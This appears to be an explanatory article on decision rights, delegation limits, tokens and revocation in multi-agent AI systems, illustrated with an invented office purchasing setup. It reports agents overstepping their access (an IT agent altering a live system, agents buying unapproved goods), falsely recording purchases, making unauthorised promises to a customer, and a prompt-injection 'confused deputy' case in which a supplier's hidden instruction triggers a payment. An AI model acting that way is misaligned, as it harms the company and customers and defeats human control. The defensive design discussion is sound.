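# Decision rights, conflict resolution and stop conditions in systems of multiple AI agents

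## What is a system of multiple AI agents, and what must be settled about each one?

A system of multiple AI agents is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that work on connected tasks and can change what the others know or do. Companies use such systems to write software, answer customers and run small shops, and in September 2026 one such system solved a famous problem in mathematics. Anyone setting up a system must settle what each agent may decide, whose decision stands when two agents disagree, and when each agent and the whole system must stop.

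The study of multi-agent systems is older than language models. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), it grew out of game theory, and its earlier agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that programmers wrote out explicitly. An agent with a language model gets most of its behaviour from training data and from instructions in ordinary prose. A designer can't predict its next decision from the code, so the limits on that decision have to be set somewhere other than the code.

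### Agents and their principals

An agent consists of a model, a loop and some tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop, in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop".

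The model only produces text. Software around it, which engineers call a harness, turns that text into actions. To find a price for a desk chair, for example, the model writes a search request, and the harness runs the search and returns the results as new text. The model then asks for a supplier's page, and the loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or the harness stops it. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. Verbs such as "plan" and "decide" are shorthand for this process and, as Reid and colleagues stress, imply nothing about human-like understanding.

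Every agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person, an organisation or another agent. Running the same model with the same instructions ten times gives ten agents, because each run has its own context, the text the model has to work from at that moment. An agent lacks any information missing from its context, even if an identical copy has it.

### Four ways to arrange them

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most builders start with a hierarchy, in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents and collects the results. A sub-agent is an agent that receives its task and authority from another agent, and it usually ends once it has returned its result. A handoff is any transfer of work from one agent to another. For example, in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, the main agent writes and edits code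 while sub-agents search a large codebase in the background and send back short findings.

A drawback of a hierarchy is that sub-agents can communicate only through the orchestrator. Suppose one sub-agent reviews a program's security and another reviews its architecture. If the security reviewer finds a flaw in the login system that affects the architecture, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and tell the architecture reviewer. Anthropic warns that critical details often get lost in the summaries after several such handoffs.

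In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order of the stages in advance. Reid and colleagues found this form in customer service, where a router agent reads a query and passes it to a specialist agent along with the complete original text. Often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding or conflict. A message bus is less rigid. Agents subscribe to kinds of event, such as security alerts about stolen passwords, and a router delivers each event to the agents that handle it. New agents are easy to add, but if the router drops or misdirects an event, the work doesn't get done and the system neither crashes nor reports an error.

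Peers are agents in the same system with no authority over one another. They can coordinate through a shared workspace, such as a database, folder or document. Each peer reads what the others have left there, acts on it and adds its own findings. No orchestrator slows them down, and if one peer fails, the rest carry on. But two peers may pursue the same lead or make incompatible changes to the same file. Anthropic considers reactive loops harder to fix than these problems. In a reactive loop, agents keep replying to each other's notes, using computing time without getting closer to a result.

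All of these arrangements can exist within one organisation, whereas a market brings together agents with different owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 of the company's employees each had an agent to buy and sell personal belongings for them. A model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, buy and pay. The agents then traded without human intervention and without asking their owners for approval. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In the version of the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

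The traders were colleagues who each got $100 from their employer, so the trial is weak evidence about agents of rival firms. Anthropic also said that it does not think real deployments should run this way. But a company can end up in a market without choosing to. If it builds an agent to deal with human suppliers and a supplier starts using an agent too, the system now includes an agent that the company doesn't control. Reid and colleagues single out this case when they sort deployments by how much governance the agents share.

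Production systems often mix these forms. For example, a system may use a hierarchy for the overall job and a shared workspace for the part that needs close collaboration.

### How such systems are used, and how large they get

Most organisations were not yet building such systems in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding. But agents working for different employees already interact by accident in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

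Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, has gone much further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs runs shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, the two workers an agent hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. Most of this account comes from the company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, who also conceded that the agents do better with simpler businesses.

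The largest example on record comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents worked on whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The group that found the answer had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, all able to exchange messages, and took about 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. Work on this problem alone produced 2.7 million messages, or more than eight a second on average, which is too fast for any person to follow.

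OpenAI's staff still directed the work. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, replaced the underlying model partway through, and passed useful findings from one group to another. Deciding when to stop searching also affects the cost. Over all the problems in the effort, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this much output would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells.

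### An office purchasing system

The much smaller system below is enough to show what has to be settled. It is invented, but it resembles a real one, the office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In that shop, a shopkeeper agent found and sold goods, a second agent made custom merchandise, and a third, acting as chief executive, had to approve all financial decisions. The shopkeeper had no means of paying, so that a human would always check before a purchase.

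Now take an office with a budget of $10,000 a month for supplies and furniture. The company is the principal, and an office manager looks after the system on its behalf. The system has these agents:

- a coordinator, the orchestrator, which receives requests and assigns the work;
- two sourcing agents, which find suppliers, obtain quotes and place orders;
- a compliance agent, which checks orders against the company's purchasing policy;
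- a payments agent, the only one with access to the bank account.

In an ordinary purchase, an employee asks for ten desk chairs in the middle of the month, when the office has spent $6,200 and has $3,800 left. The coordinator records the request and sends it to both sourcing agents with a price limit of $2,500 and a delivery date. One returns a quote of $2,400, and the other returns a quote of $2,150 from a different supplier. The coordinator picks the cheaper offer and sends it to the compliance agent, which confirms that the supplier is on the approved list and that the chairs meet the safety standard. The sourcing agent places the order. When the invoice arrives, the payments agent checks it against the order, pays $2,150 and updates the ledger to show $1,650 left for the month.

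Nothing went wrong, but it is hard to say who approved the purchase. The coordinator chose the offer, the compliance agent passed it and the payments agent released the money. The office manager, whose budget it was, took no part. If the payments agent pays every invoice that matches an order, its check is clerical and the approval happened earlier. If it can refuse for other reasons, it is also an approver, perhaps without the company having intended it. Naming an approver is also not enough to ensure good decisions. At Anthropic's shop, the executive agent refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic observed that it shared many of the shopkeeper agent's blind spots, since both ran on the same model.

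A conflict arises if the cheaper supplier will hold its price for only an hour. The sourcing agent therefore places the order at 10:40, while the compliance check is still running. At 11:00 the compliance agent returns a refusal, because the supplier is not on the approved list. Cancelling costs 20 per cent of the price, or $430. Both agents have done the jobs they were given, but the company must now either keep the order and break its own policy, or cancel it and pay $430 for nothing. More computation won't settle this. Someone has to have decided beforehand whether a refusal can undo an order, or whether an order may go out before the check is complete.

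A sourcing agent also needs a rule for when to stop searching. Suppose each further round of searching costs $20 in computing. A second round finds an offer of $2,090, which saves $60, but a third finds one of $2,075, which saves only $15, less than the round cost. An instruction to "find the best price" gives the agent no reason to stop after either round, because it can't rule out a cheaper quote. If two sourcing agents each treat the other's latest quote as the figure to beat, they enter a reactive loop, in which they keep searching and never order the chairs.

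### Why rules for one agent are not enough

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of agents is not necessarily safe just because each agent is. Rules such as never spending more than the remaining budget, buying only from approved suppliers and stopping when the task is done might be enough for a single agent that handles one request after another, but they may not be enough for a group. In their 2026 report, they cite a study in which Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents.

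Part of the trouble is that an agent can delegate a task without passing on the limits that came with it. The coordinator's instructions contain the $2,500 ceiling, but if a sourcing agent starts a helper of its own and writes only "order ten chairs", the helper has a task and no ceiling. Receiving agents tend to assume that a request from above is authorized, so the helper is unlikely to ask. In software work, programmers build long chains of this kind deliberately. Osmani, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, advises them to let an orchestrator start two "feature leads", each of which starts specialists of its own. The orchestrator's context stays short because it never sees what the specialists are doing. A rule that binds the orchestrator therefore does little to constrain agents two levels down, which the orchestrator may not know exist.

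Agents also act at the same time. If $3,800 remains, one sourcing agent might be buying the chairs for $2,150 while the other is buying monitors for $1,900. Both read the ledger at 10:00, see $3,800, and place their orders because each is within the remaining budget. The orders total $4,050, which is $250 too much, although each agent followed its rule exactly. A single agent handling the requests in turn would have seen $1,650 left after buying the chairs and held the monitors back. Programmers usually prevent this kind of overspend by locking the ledger so that only one agent can use it at a time. But the money then goes to whichever agent reaches the ledger first, without anyone at the company having decided whether chairs or monitors matter more.

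Human organisations manage the same difficulties with measures such as narrow permissions for each role and a separation between the person who requests a payment and the person who approves it. Reid and colleagues think much of this carries over to agents, but they also describe where it fails. Errors can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can step in, a flaw in one set of instructions appears in every copy at once, and the threat of dismissal does not deter agents.

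Finally, no agent in the purchasing system sees the whole state. The coordinator has summaries, the compliance agent has the order, and the payments agent has an invoice. If the employee withdraws the request at 10:50 with a message to the coordinator, the payments agent's context doesn't change, and a matching invoice still looks ready to pay. A shared record helps only if its entries are true. Andon Labs had an agent buy supplies for a conference while about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent it requests, and Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders, noted items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Any other agent that relied on those notes would have had no reason to buy the missing items.

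## What does it mean for an agent to hold a decision right?

A decision right is the authority to make a given kind of decision, within stated limits, so that others must treat it as settled. In the purchasing system, the coordinator holds such a right if the sourcing agents have to order from whichever supplier it picks. It is easy to confuse this authority with three other things: ability (being able to bring something about), permission (what the software lets an agent do) and accountability (having to explain the result and bear the consequences). Each pair can come apart:

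| Present | Missing | Case from the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Permission | A sourcing agent has no access to the bank account. But the payments agent pays any invoice that matches an order, so a sourcing agent can move money by ordering something nobody asked for. |
| Permission | Authority | A supplier's website accepts orders of up to $10,000 from the sourcing agent's login. The coordinator set a limit of $2,500. |
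| Authority | Ability | The coordinator may choose between two quotes, but one of them never reached its context. |
| Permission | Accountability | Only the payments agent has access to the bank account. If it pays the wrong supplier, a manager has to explain the loss. |
| Accountability | Ability | The office manager answers for an order that a sourcing agent placed at 3 a.m., and had no chance to stop it. |
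| Authority | Accountability | The compliance agent's refusal of a supplier stands. If the refusal was a mistake and the chairs cost $250 more elsewhere, the company pays the difference. |

An AI agent can have permission to use information without having the authority to make promises based on it. Subbarayalu's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* describes an insurer's agent that had access to product information, though nobody had decided what it could promise to a particular customer. The agent confirmed to a customer in writing that their policy included a certain rider, an optional extra clause, when it didn't, and a human reviewer noticed only three weeks later. Subbarayalu doesn't name the insurer, so outsiders can't check the details, but the mistake is easy to make. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the tools available to an agent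 show only what it can call. Permission settings are also a poor guide to what people intend. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants often gave agents too much permission or too little.

### Where to place a decision, and how to divide it

Much of the theory of decision rights comes from economists' work on companies. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action", and ask who in a firm should have it. Their answer depends on specific knowledge, meaning knowledge that is costly to pass on, such as a machine operator's feel for one particular machine. A firm can either pass this knowledge to the person making the decision or give the decision right to someone who already has the knowledge. Moving a decision down the hierarchy reduces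 the cost of mistakes caused by poor information, but raises the cost of subordinates pursuing their own aims. The best place for the decision is where the sum of these two costs is lowest.

Suppose that if the office manager chose the supplier for each furniture purchase, the company would lose $120 through poor information and nothing through conflicting aims. If the coordinator chose, it would lose $50 through poor information and $20 through conflicting aims, or $70 in total. If a sourcing agent chose, it would lose $10 through poor information and $90 through conflicting aims, or $100 in total. The total loss is lowest with the coordinator, so the coordinator should hold the decision right.

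This still matters for software agents, even though they can copy text easily, because Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, and an agent's context has limited room. They also observe that a fact that is easy to pass on may never be sent, because nobody knew beforehand that it would matter. One short message could have told the payments agent that the employee withdrew the request for chairs at 10:50, but nobody sent it.

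Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps:

- initiation, which means proposing something;
- ratification, which means choosing the proposals that go ahead;
- implementation, which means carrying them out;
- monitoring, which means measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly.

One person usually handles both initiation and implementation. Fama and Jensen argue that this person should not also have sole control of ratification and monitoring for the same decision. In the chair purchase, the sourcing agent initiated the decision with a quote and implemented it by placing the order. The coordinator ratified it by choosing the offer, subject to the compliance agent's check. Nobody monitored the purchase, which is easy to miss if one asks only who approved it.

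Fama and Jensen make an exception for small firms in which an owner decides everything, because the owner also bears the losses. An AI agent can't qualify because it owns nothing and bears no liability, so it loses nothing from a bad purchase. By their reasoning, the steps of a decision should be separate even in a system of two or three agents, just as they expect in small non-profits, whose managers don't bear the losses either.

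The analogy with employees does not extend to incentives. Both papers rely on pay, promotion and reputation to make people use their decision rights well. Jensen and Meckling define ownership as a decision right plus the right to sell it and keep the proceeds, and an AI agent has no proceeds to keep. An agent may still pursue aims other than the company's because of its training or instructions. The company then has the problem of conflicting aims that Jensen and Meckling describe, but lacks their main remedy. It can still set limits, have others check the agent's work, and take the right away.

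### Whose decision takes effect

A person may hold a decision right and hardly ever decide anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior who has studied the options picks the one she prefers. A superior who hasn't studied them accepts the subordinate's suggestion, for fear of picking something worse. Her expected gain is

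E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her study,

where E is the probability that she is informed, e is the probability that the subordinate is, B is what her preferred option would gain her, and α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's preferred option.

Suppose the office manager must approve 100 small purchases a month and has time to study ten of them (E = 0.1). The agents have good information about 90 per cent of purchases (e = 0.9), the best offer saves $20, and α is 0.7. The manager really decides ten purchases, the agents' suggestion stands in 81, and nobody knows enough to buy in the other nine. Studying one more purchase raises its expected saving from $12.60 to $20. At $45 an hour, the extra $7.40 justifies about ten minutes of the manager's time. If the agents' choices improve and α rises to 0.95, the gain drops to $2.90, which justifies only about four minutes.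 So the better the agents' suggestions usually are, the less reason the manager has to read them, and the more likely a rare bad one is to get through.

In Subbarayalu's example of the same decline, a compliance team reviews 40 messages a day, and its average review time falls from four minutes to 22 seconds over six months. A count of approvals wouldn't reveal this. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates. Fast agents that ask for many approvals create both conditions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a survey of 59 papers and 21 production systems in which Wang and colleagues conclude that current mechanisms leave users caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy.

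Aghion and Tirole see advantages in giving up formal authority. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good options and is more willing to take the job. Neither advantage has an obvious counterpart in software, since a sourcing agent searches because it is instructed to. In any case, *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Similarly, an agent's decision right binds the other agents, but it binds the company only until the company withdraws it.

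The other agents also need a way to tell a decision from an ordinary message. In Jones and Sergot's account of institutional power, an act counts as a decision under an institution's rules only if the right person performs it. Artikis and Sergot apply this idea to a protocol for buying and selling digital goods in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. A customer's message accepting a quote creates a contract, and with it an obligation to deliver, only if the customer has the power to accept the quote at that moment. Among other things, the quote must not have expired.

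An agent can have the power to do something without being allowed to do it. Artikis and Sergot borrow an example from Makinson about a priest whose church forbids him to marry a certain couple. If he performs the ceremony anyway, the marriage is valid, although the church may punish him. In their protocol, a merchant may send one customer up to ten unsolicited quotes. Under one version of the rules, the customer can still validly accept an eleventh, but the merchant pays a fine. A fine doesn't affect a merchant with no money, so the rules also suspend a merchant whose fines reach 100, and its quotes then have no effect. AI agents have no money of their own, so only the suspension is useful for them.

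Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich note in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computer systems generally treat being allowed to do something and having the power to do it as the same thing. A company with purchasing agents has reason to distinguish the two. It can make an approval void unless the compliance agent wrote it, because only its own agents rely on that approval. It can't do the same with an order, because the supplier may ship the goods regardless of the company's rules. The harness therefore has to block forbidden messages to outsiders before they are sent. Even a harmless message can cause trouble if the recipient mistakes it for a decision. Subbarayalu describes a healthcare agent that summarised a case and sent a message that the recipient read as clinical approval.

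### The decision-right record

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that designers should keep the specification of who decides what separate from the agents. They report that 79 per cent of the failures Cemri and colleagues found in more than 1,600 runs came from faults of specification and coordination, such as unclear roles and missing constraints, rather than from limitations of the model. Writing down decision rights makes unclear roles visible, though it won't prevent all of these failures.

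In Hart's analysis, cited by Sileno and colleagues, a legal power has three dimensions: who qualifies to use it, how they must use it, and what it covers. A record for agents needs more detail, and nine fields cover what the other agents and the harness need: the type of decision, its object, the holder, the limits, the conditions, the expiry, whether the holder may delegate the right, who may veto the decision, and who answers for it. The last field always names a person or a company. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that limits name the allowed operation as well as the resource, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database. It also recommends separate rules for what an agent may delegate, because an agent can be good at its own task without knowing enough to judge other agents. Delegation may reduce authority but never increase it, a rule known as attenuation.

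The table below is a first attempt for the purchasing system. It adds a finance manager, who oversees the bank account.

| Decision | Object | Holder | Limits | Conditions | Expires | May delegate? | Veto | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a request | Supplies and furniture | Coordinator | $2,500 per request | Ledger shows enough money | End of month | No | Office manager | Office manager |
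| Choose an offer | Quotes for an accepted request | Coordinator | Price limit of the request | Two quotes, delivery on time | When the quote lapses | No | Compliance agent | Office manager |
| Pass or refuse an order | Supplier and goods | Compliance agent | Approved list, safety standard | Full order in its context | When the order changes | Yes, to any agent | Office manager | Office manager |
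| Place an order | The chosen offer | Either sourcing agent | $2,500 and the money left | Coordinator has chosen | When the quote lapses | Yes, to a helper with the same limits | Compliance agent | Office manager |
| Pay an invoice | Suppliers' invoices | Payments agent | Amount of the order | Invoice matches an order | Due date | No | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Record spending | The ledger | Payments agent | Actual payments only | Payment has gone out | End of month | No | Finance manager | Finance manager |

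### Testing the table

The table has three kinds of fault, although it looks complete. A gap is a decision that will come up but that nobody is allowed to make. An overlap is a decision that two holders are allowed to make independently. Self-approval occurs when one holder is allowed to both propose something and approve it.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such faults. For each outcome, the method finds the smallest groups of participants that can bring it about, meaning groups that would fail if any member dropped out. If no group can bring about the outcome, there is a gap. If several alternative groups can, there may be an overlap. If one participant can do so alone where the company wanted two, there is self-approval.

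The table has two gaps. Nobody may cancel an order when an employee withdraws a request, and nobody may approve a request for $3,000.

The overlap is in the budget. Each sourcing agent may spend "the money left", so together they could overspend on the chairs and monitors. Both can collect quotes without harm, so having two agents is not itself a problem. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement replication, because the second agent can do alone what the first could already do alone. In separation, the second agent has to take part before anything happens.

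Self-approval is harder to see. The compliance agent may delegate its check to any agent, including the coordinator, which would then be checking its own choice. Delegating to a helper that the coordinator started would be little better. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an analysis according to which humans cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". The payments agent also makes payments and keeps the only record of them. Fama and Jensen mention a similar concern among auditors, who advise that whoever bills customers should not receive or record the payments.

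These changes repair the faults:

| Decision | Holder | Limits and conditions | Fault repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | Coordinator | Only if the employee has withdrawn the request and the fee is at most $100 | Gap |
| Approve anything above the agents' limits | Office manager | Within the $10,000 budget; the finance manager decides on the office manager's own requests | Gap |
| Reserve money before an order | Coordinator | Reserved and spent money together never exceed $10,000; sourcing agents may spend only what it has reserved | Overlap |
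| Pass or refuse an order | Compliance agent | As before, but it may not delegate | Self-approval |
| Compare the ledger with the bank statement | Finance manager | Every week | Self-approval |

The coordinator now reserves $2,150 of the remaining $3,800 for the chairs. That leaves $1,650, so the $1,900 monitors have to wait. Whether the monitors should have come first is a separate question that requires a precedence rule.

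The company should run the same test on the software, because the table shows only who may act. On paper, paying for the chairs takes four agents: a sourcing agent, the coordinator, the compliance agent and the payments agent. But if the payments agent only matches invoices to orders, it and a sourcing agent can complete the payment without the other two. To make the other two agents' approvals necessary, the harness must hold each payment until both are on file. Each approval should also apply only to the exact order it was given for. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, similarly ties each approval to the exact bytes of a program, and no agent both writes a program and runs it. An agent can grant authority to agents it has started, but never to itself.

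Chen and colleagues tested which of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, three coding agents could bring about in 13 configurations. With its approval settings on, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could bring about 597, but 279 of these needed a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model. In Full Access mode it could bring about all 599 alone, so the mode added two outcomes and removed a check from 279. Another coding agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts its file-editing tool, but the agent could still edit the same files through shell commands, so it could bring about the same 537 outcomes in both modes tested.

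The method has two weaknesses. It counts a reviewing model as a full participant even if the model approves nearly everything, and Anthropic's executive agent showed that a second agent may add little. It also counts an outcome as possible if any state of the system allows it. It would therefore miss a gap that opens only while the office manager is on holiday, so the company has to check such cases separately.

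### Agents, actions and effects

In the record, each right belongs to a particular agent and covers a particular kind of decision. Subbarayalu argues that authority should depend on the action rather than the agent. Subbarayalu's framework sorts eight kinds of action into five levels, according to how reversible they are, whether they bind the organisation, and four other variables. Reading is at the lowest level, sending something to outsiders requires a named human's approval, and only humans may delete. So one agent may read a customer's record, draft a reply and propose a payment, each at a different level. Setting authority by action would have helped in one of Subbarayalu's cases, where an IT agent diagnosed a fault and then used the access it had for the diagnosis to change the live system.

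Kinds of action are coarse categories, though. "Update" is at the second level, where agents act within limits approved in advance. Correcting a supplier's phone number and changing its bank account number are both updates, but the second redirects every later payment. The action alone also doesn't show whether an agent approved its own proposal. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, adds that authority may be spread over several stages of one decision. The record therefore needs to include the holder as well as the action.

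A more basic difficulty is that nobody can list everything an open-ended agent might do. Zhou and Zhang explain that users typically specify a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information. It may discover a resource or switch to another tool only after seeing intermediate results. A sourcing agent asked for ten chairs might rent them, bid for them at an auction, or ask another office for its spare ones, and the table covers none of these actions.

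The answer is to limit resources and effects instead. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody can describe the projects in advance either, so the contract settles who chooses rather than what they choose. Jensen and Meckling argue that a budget in money leaves room for local knowledge, whereas detailed rules exclude good options along with bad ones unless whoever writes them knows everything. The company could let a sourcing agent get the chairs in any way it likes, provided that it spends at most $2,500, commits the company for no longer than a year and sends no employee's details to outsiders. These limits apply whether it buys, rents or borrows. OpenCode's planning mode, by contrast, restricted one tool, and the agent could still produce the effect by other means.

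Bounds on effects have weaknesses too. An agent can split a $4,000 purchase into two orders of $2,000, so the company needs to limit both the total and each order. A bound on one step may also fail to constrain the next. Zhou and Zhang stress that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. A sourcing agent that is allowed to read the seating plan could pass it to a supplier's design service unless something checks what the agent sends.

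Promises are the hardest effects to bound. The insurer's agent spent no money and needed only permission to write to customers. A harness can add up dollars exactly, but recognising a promise in a paragraph takes judgement, usually by another model, which can be wrong. The safest default is to send a human anything that no bound covers. But each such case adds another approval request, and the office manager already has time to study only ten in a hundred.

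## How can one agent pass authority to another without it growing?

A short formula states the rule of attenuation. If S(parent) is everything the delegating agent may do and G is what it grants, the sub-agent may do

S(child) = S(parent) ∩ G,

which means only the things that lie in both. For money, the intersection is the smaller of the two limits, and for deadlines it is the earlier one. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), software outside the agents computes this at every handover, with the sub-agent's role in the place of G. Since a handover can only cut something away, an agent at the end of a long chain never has more authority than any agent above it.

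Designs differ in what happens when an agent tries to grant more authority than it has. Suppose a sourcing agent with a spending limit of $2,500 starts a helper with a limit of $3,000. The formula trims the helper's limit to $2,500. *L3M* refuses the request, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, treat it as malformed. Trimming lets the work continue, but the sourcing agent may go on planning as if the helper could spend $3,000. Refusal looks safer because it exposes the mismatch before any agent spends money.

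### A chain with three links

The decision-right record gave the right to place orders directly to the sourcing agents. Suppose it reaches them through the coordinator instead, and one of them passes part of it on to a helper, all on a Monday morning:

| Link | May order | At most | Until | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager to coordinator | Furniture from approved suppliers | $2,500 | Friday 17:00 | 2 |
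| Coordinator to sourcing agent | Desk chairs from approved suppliers | $2,500 | Tuesday 17:00 | 1 |
| Sourcing agent to helper | Desk chairs from the approved supplier that quoted $2,150 | $2,150 | Monday 12:00 | 0 |

The helper can't order desks, and it can't accept a delivery charge that brings the total to $2,200. If the supplier's website is down until 14:00, the helper's authority will have lapsed and the sourcing agent will have to issue a new grant, which it may do until Tuesday evening. The helper also can't start a helper of its own, because no further handovers remain.

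Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a stricter version of the rule. A delegated grant must name exactly the same action and resource as its parent, expire no later, permit no more calls, and have a smaller remaining depth. Because depth is a whole number that falls at every link, every chain ends. But depth doesn't limit how many agents each agent can delegate to, so a coordinator with two handovers left could start fifty sourcing agents.

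Revocation works only if the software checks the whole chain. Suppose the office manager revokes the coordinator's grant at 11:30 and the helper submits an order at 11:40. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's design, a gateway in front of the tools starts with the helper's grant. It checks the signature, compares the limits with those of the grant above, and looks for a revocation, then does the same for each grant up the chain. When it reaches the coordinator's revoked grant, it refuses the order, even though the helper's own grant runs until noon. The gateway repeats all these checks for every call. If the manager had revoked only the sourcing agent's grant, the helper would still have lost its authority, but the coordinator could have appointed another sourcing agent. Neither revocation would cancel an order that had already gone out at 11:25.

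### The confused deputy

Attenuation limits the authority an agent receives from others, but it doesn't stop an agent from using its own authority on someone else's behalf. For example, a supplier might hide a sentence in a quote asking the office to pay a $900 deposit into a new account. The sourcing agent has no access to the bank, so it forwards the request to the payments agent, which has access and pays the deposit, even though nobody's authority has grown. Security researchers call the payments agent a confused deputy, a term that goes back to Hardy in 1988, because it has used its wide permissions for a party that has few.

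One remedy is to make the payments agent act on the requester's authority. A gateway at the bank would then require a grant for this particular payment, passed down from a person through the sourcing agent. The sourcing agent has no grant for deposits, so the payment fails however convincing the message is. Agents can still send each other information freely, because a message carries no authority by itself.

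That leaves legitimate payments whose recipient an attacker has changed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore also check where such details come from. Their system accepts a recipient named in the user's instructions, but not one that appears only in a retrieved document. They tested it on two public collections of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, one with 949 attacked cases and the other with 1,054. No attack succeeded when GPT-5.4 was the agent. Across the models they tested, the share of users' tasks completed under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the share for unprotected agents. But they wrote the policies for the test domains themselves and ran each condition only once. A company that marks the wrong source as trusted would lose the protection.

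Common software for building agents leaves most of the work of limiting delegated authority to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in limits on delegation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, restricts each token to a particular server but has no way to narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi ran attacks only on LangGraph, and for the others they inspected the code or read the specification.

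In their simulation, a compromised sub-agent that had inherited the main agent's credentials could take all 8,100 possible actions, while one granted authority only for its own task could take 1.5 on average. The first figure follows from the set-up, since the inherited credentials covered every action. The comparison shows how much inherited credentials can expose in an environment of that size, but gives little indication of how often such attacks happen. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells software to control agents.

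### Tokens, credentials and mandates

An agent usually proves its authority with a token, a piece of data that the receiving service can check. The most familiar kind comes from OAuth, a standard that lets people connect an app to a service such as their calendar without sharing their password. The user consents, a server issues a token with a fixed scope and lifetime, and the app presents it to the calendar service.

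Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give two reasons why OAuth's scoped tokens suit agents poorly. A scope lists actions in advance, but an agent may come up with an action nobody listed. A token's contents also can't change after the server issues it, so a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. Token exchange, a later addition to OAuth, eases the second problem by having a server issue a new token at each link and record who delegated to whom. The standard doesn't ensure that each new token is narrower than the last, but a server can enforce this. Dantuluri and Sundi built their own system on such exchanges. OAuth can therefore cover chains of agents, but every link requires another request to a server.

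A macaroon is a token that any holder can narrow without asking anyone. The issuer runs the token's identifier and a secret key through a one-way function to produce a code. To add a restriction such as "only chairs", the holder puts the current code and the restriction through the function and passes on the new code instead of the old one. The next holder can add "only until noon" in the same way, but it can't remove "only chairs" because it would need the earlier code, which it never received and can't calculate. The service repeats the calculation from the secret key and accepts the token if the final code matches and every restriction holds.

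To verify a macaroon, the service needs the secret key or has to ask someone who has it. Biscuit tokens, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) compares with macaroons, use public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify them offline. Neither design forces an agent to narrow its token before passing it on, so a careless coordinator can give a sourcing agent its full authority, and the service will accept the token. Some systems avoid this by involving a person. *FactGate* (2026), which controls agents' access to data, requires a human to approve every grant to a sub-agent. That would add to the requests the office manager already has no time to read.

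Agents from different companies may not share a server. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent an identifier made from a public key, so the agent can prove its identity by signing with the matching private key. A signed credential then ties the agent to a responsible person for a limited time. A supplier that had never dealt with the buyer could use this credential to check who is responsible for the agent, but not whether the buyer still has money in the budget.

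A payment mandate is a signed permission to spend on a principal's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses the mandates in AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents. Their main advantage is that they limit losses. If the office signs a mandate for $2,150 and the chairs never arrive, it loses at most $2,150. AP2 cannot check whether the chairs arrived, hold the money until they do, or recover it afterwards.

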